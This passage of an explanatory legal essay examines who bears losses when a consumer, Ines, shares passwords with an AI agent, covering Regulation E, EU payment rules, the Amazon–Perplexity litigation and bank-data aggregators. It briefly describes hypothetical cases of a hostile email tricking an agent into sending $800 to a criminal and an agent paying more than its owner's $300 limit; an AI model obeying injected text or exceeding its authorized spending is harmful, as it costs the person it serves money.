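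South and colleagues think it is uncertain how these doctrines will adapt to software that learns and acts autonomously. Apparent authority is also hard to apply when an agent impersonates Ines, because the airline thinks it is dealing with Ines herself. Verifiable delegation would remove much of the guesswork. An airline that can read a $600 limit in the agent's token can't reasonably believe that the agent is allowed to spend $900.

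In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for what its chatbot had told a customer, because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. The same reasoning would make Ines responsible for what her agent does. This would be harsher on her because an airline can choose and test its chatbot, while she can't inspect a model that its maker may replace overnight.

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 US states have adopted, gives some relief for mistakes. According to South and colleagues, a person who makes an error while dealing with an automated system may be able to escape the consequences if the system offered no reasonable way to correct it. That helps someone who types 11 tickets instead of 1, but it is doubtful that the Act helps Ines if her own software made the error.

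### Regulation E and its limits

Regulation E sets the main rules for transfers from personal bank accounts in the United States. It also covers debit cards and many payment apps, since the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* count any company that holds a consumer's account as a financial institution. Business accounts fall under other rules, which are usually less generous.

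A transfer is unauthorized if someone other than the consumer started it without actual authority and the consumer got no benefit from it. The bank can't rely on apparent authority here, although a credit card company can. If the transfer was unauthorized, the consumer's liability depends on how quickly she reports the problem:

| When Ines tells the bank | The most she can lose |
|---|---|
| Within two business days of learning that her card or password was stolen | $50 |
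| Later than that | $500 |
| More than 60 days after the bank sent a statement showing an unauthorized transfer | Also every later transfer that a report within the 60 days would have prevented |

The $500 is a ceiling, as an official example from the CFPB shows. A thief steals a woman's card on Monday, and she notices the same day but doesn't report it until Friday. The thief takes $100 on Tuesday and $600 on Thursday. She is liable for $50 of the first transfer, because it happened within two business days of her learning of the theft, and for all of the second. That adds up to $650, so the cap reduces her liability to $500.

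The bank can't charge her anything unless it told her beforehand about her liability, whom to notify and which days are business days, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*. The statute, as published by GovInfo, allows her more than two business days to notify the bank in circumstances such as a hospital stay or extended travel. Carelessness doesn't raise the limits on her liability, even if she wrote her PIN on her card. Contract terms that waive these protections are void, so the bank can't increase her liability for unauthorized transfers by forbidding her to share her password.

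But the eCFR, the government's online code, does not count a transfer as unauthorized if the consumer gave the "access device" to the person who made the transfer, unless she has notified the bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorized. An access device can be a card or a code, so a bank password qualifies. If Ines gives her brother the password and he empties the account before she notifies the bank, the bank does not have to reimburse her.

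### An $800 transfer in three versions

Suppose first that a thief gets Ines's bank password from a leak and sends himself $800. If she sees an alert that evening and calls the bank the next morning, she loses at most $50. The limit is still $50 if she calls a week later and no more money has been taken. She could lose $500 if she learned that her password had been stolen, didn't tell the bank, and the thief took the $800 on the fourth business day after that, but the bank would have to establish that an earlier report would have prevented the transfer.

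In the second version, Ines has given her agent the password, and a hostile email makes the agent send $800 to a criminal. The law is unsettled. The bank can argue that she furnished the password to the agent, or to the company that runs it, so she bears the whole loss. Ines can reply that the exclusion applies to a "person", that software isn't one, and that she never gave the password to the criminal behind the transfer. If that argument succeeds, she would lose at most $50. The bank might answer that if the agent is merely her tool, she started the transfer herself.

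The closest official guidance predates today's agents. In an answer updated in June 2021, CFPB staff wrote that a consumer whom a fraudster tricks into revealing account details has not furnished an access device, so transfers the fraudster then makes are unauthorized. This should help Ines if a criminal gets the password from her agent and logs in himself. It helps less if the agent sends the money, because she gave the agent her password willingly and the criminal deceived the agent, not her. She still seems to have the better argument, since the liability limits exist to protect consumers from strangers' fraud, but she might have to fight a test case over $800.

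In the third version, no criminal is involved. Ines tells the agent to pay a builder a deposit of up to $300, and it pays $800 because the builder asked for that much. This is the clearest case and the worst for her. Under the official commentary on Regulation E, reproduced in Chan Robles' *12 C.F.R. Supplement I to Part 205*, a consumer who gives an access device and authority to someone such as a family member is fully liable if that person exceeds the authority, until she notifies the bank. Treating the agent as a tool wouldn't help Ines, because she would then count as having made the payment herself. She can ask the builder to return the $500, and a signed payment mandate would help her prove what she had approved, but the bank doesn't have to refund her.

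Disconnecting the agent in its maker's app doesn't notify the bank, so Ines's revocation drill should include a message to the bank.

### Consent and gross negligence in Europe

European law has no equivalent exclusion for people the customer gave a password to. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive (2015), a payment is authorized only if the payer consented to it in the form she agreed with her bank. If a payment is unauthorized and follows a theft, she bears at most €50, and usually nothing if she couldn't have noticed the theft before the payment. The UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017 have the same structure, with a limit of £35.

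The customer loses this protection if, through gross negligence, she fails in her duty to take all reasonable steps to keep her security credentials safe. She then bears the full loss up to the time she notifies the bank. The directive's preamble describes gross negligence as a significant degree of carelessness, for example keeping the credentials next to the card in a form that anyone could easily find. The bank has to prove gross negligence, and a record that someone used the right password isn't necessarily enough.

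Pasting a bank password into a chat looks rather like the example in the preamble. Saving it in an encrypted vault that fills it in for a widely used agent looks more careful, but the bank could still argue that the customer gave a program control of her account knowing that strangers can trick such programs. If the bank did not require strong authentication, which normally means two factors, she bears no loss unless she acted fraudulently. This rule protects her less if the agent could supply both factors.

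| How the 800 left the account | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| A thief used a stolen password | Usually $50 at most, more after a late report | €50 at most, or €800 if she was grossly negligent |
| Hostile text made her agent send it | Unsettled: $50 or $800 | Unsettled: €50 at most if the payment was unauthorized and she was not grossly negligent, otherwise €800 |
| Her agent paid more than she allowed | $800 | Unsettled: €800 if the agent's confirmation counts as her consent |

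Ines's bank is most likely to refund her if her password is stolen, which could happen even without an agent, and least likely to refund losses from the risks she adds by sharing it. So she shouldn't assume a much smaller loss in the break-even sum just because banks usually refund fraud victims.

### When the website objects

Ines may also lose her account. Many services forbid customers to share passwords or use automated tools, and she accepted those terms when she signed up. Amazon's Conditions of Use have a section on agents, defined as "any software or service that takes autonomous or semi-autonomous action" on someone's behalf, according to PPC Land's *Amazon forces shoppers into arbitration five years after dropping it*. The conditions also require customers to resolve disputes through individual arbitration, so a shopper who wants to contest a closed account may not be able to go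 to court.

Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity tested whether a user's permission is enough for an AI agent to shop in the user's account, as the assistant in Perplexity's AI browser, Comet, can do on Amazon. On October 31, 2025, Amazon's lawyer demanded that Perplexity stop what he called covert intrusion into Amazon's store (Kaba, 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist*). Amazon sued in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law.

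In March 2026, Amazon won a court order requiring Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon users' accounts. Judge Maxine Chesney found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission, but without authorization by Amazon", as Courthouse News reported. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), she relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*. In that case, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a website may block a company even though users had shared their logins with that company. The appeals court suspended Chesney's order while it considered the Amazon case.

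On August 4, 2026, it overturned the order. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) sets out the reasoning:

1. The law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorization, and that word refers to a person or company.
2. The assistant is a tool, so it can't be the one who accesses Amazon.
3. It sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and gets instructions back, but only the user's own browser exchanges data with Amazon.
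4. The user is therefore the one who accesses Amazon, not Perplexity.

The judges also worried that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary users of such browsers criminally liable. On September 10 the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to block Perplexity, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

The ruling gives Ines less freedom than it may seem to. The judges wrote that they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and the third step depends on how Comet works. Muse and the browser in ChatGPT Work run on their makers' computers, so those computers would contact Amazon, which is closer to the situation in *Power Ventures*. Ropes & Gray warns that a court might decide differently about that design.

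The court also left Amazon free to enforce its terms against users. In comments on McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the law professor Eric Goldman asks what the decision means for users, since the law now regards them as the ones who entered the site. A contract claim can succeed even when a hacking claim fails. The data company hiQ won an appeals ruling that copying LinkedIn's public pages probably wasn't hacking. But a court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and LinkedIn then won a judgment that included $500,000 in damages. A shop is unlikely to sue Ines for sending an agent to buy a kettle. It is much more likely to close her account, which may hold gift card credit and years of purchases.

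Amazon has since relied on its terms of use. In September it began blocking Muse after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the product. Amazon told shoppers in a message that access by an unauthorized agent violated conditions "to which our customers have agreed", according to Constantin (2026), *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. It also filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of making a statement to the appeals court that did not match what Perplexity's own servers did. The accusation could matter a good deal because the ruling depended on what those servers did.

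Amazon complains that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials, although Meta says the agent can't see them. Amazon argues that a shop should be able to decide whether to take part, as restaurants do with delivery apps. That is reasonable, and a shop can't make that decision if an agent hides what it is. But Amazon also has a commercial motive. Perplexity says Amazon's lawsuit is meant to suppress a rival that undermines its advertising, and *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) describes a wider fight over who controls the relationship with the customer. Goldman says that if every website can create legal barriers through its terms, people may break them without knowing, but that Amazon had made its wishes about agents very clear.

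Whoever is right, Ines can give permission only for herself, so she should check the service's terms before letting an agent use her account, especially if she stands to lose something she can't replace.

### What happened with bank-data aggregators

People gave their bank passwords to software long before AI agents existed. From about 1999, companies called aggregators, such as Yodlee and later Mint and Plaid, collected a customer's balances from several banks in one place. They asked for each bank's password, logged in as the customer and copied the figures from the page, a practice known as screen scraping.

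Aggregators stopped using customers' passwords to scrape data from many large banks for several reasons. The logins burdened the banks' servers and looked like attacks, and in late 2015 some big American banks temporarily restricted them. In 2016 JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, argued to shareholders that customers would bear the loss if an aggregator's employee misused a password, and warned that they might not realize it. Scraping was also unreliable for the aggregators, because it failed whenever a bank redesigned its page or added a one-time code. Plaid, an aggregator, later agreed to pay $58 million to settle users' claims, including that its login screens imitated those of their banks, though it denied wrongdoing.

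The replacement was a form of delegation in which the customer chooses on the bank's own page which accounts to share. JPMorgan and the software company Intuit agreed to do this in 2017. The EU required banks to open payment accounts to licensed companies, which since September 2019 have had to identify themselves to the bank. If a licensed company starts an unauthorized payment, the bank refunds the customer first and then seeks compensation from the company. This is a good model for agents because the customer doesn't have to work out who was at fault before she gets her money back.

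The United States relied more on private agreements. The CFPB adopted a rule on data sharing in October 2024, but a court put it on hold a year later while the bureau reconsidered it.

The history shows that an industry can give up shared passwords, but the change took about 20 years, and agents present a harder problem. Most aggregators only read data, so a mistake produced a wrong chart in a budgeting app, whereas an agent can spend the money. Aggregators also ran fixed programs that collected much the same data each day, while nobody can list in advance everything an agent might do in an account. Banks are closely regulated and had their own reasons to stop customers sharing passwords. But an online shop that earns money from advertising may prefer not to have agents at all, and no regulator is likely to make every shop, airline and forum build an interface for them.

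An official interface also gives its owner bargaining power. In 2025, JPMorgan negotiated fees from Plaid for access to customers' data. If airlines do the same, Ines may have to pay extra to send an agent the safe way, or the airline may admit only agents whose makers have paid.
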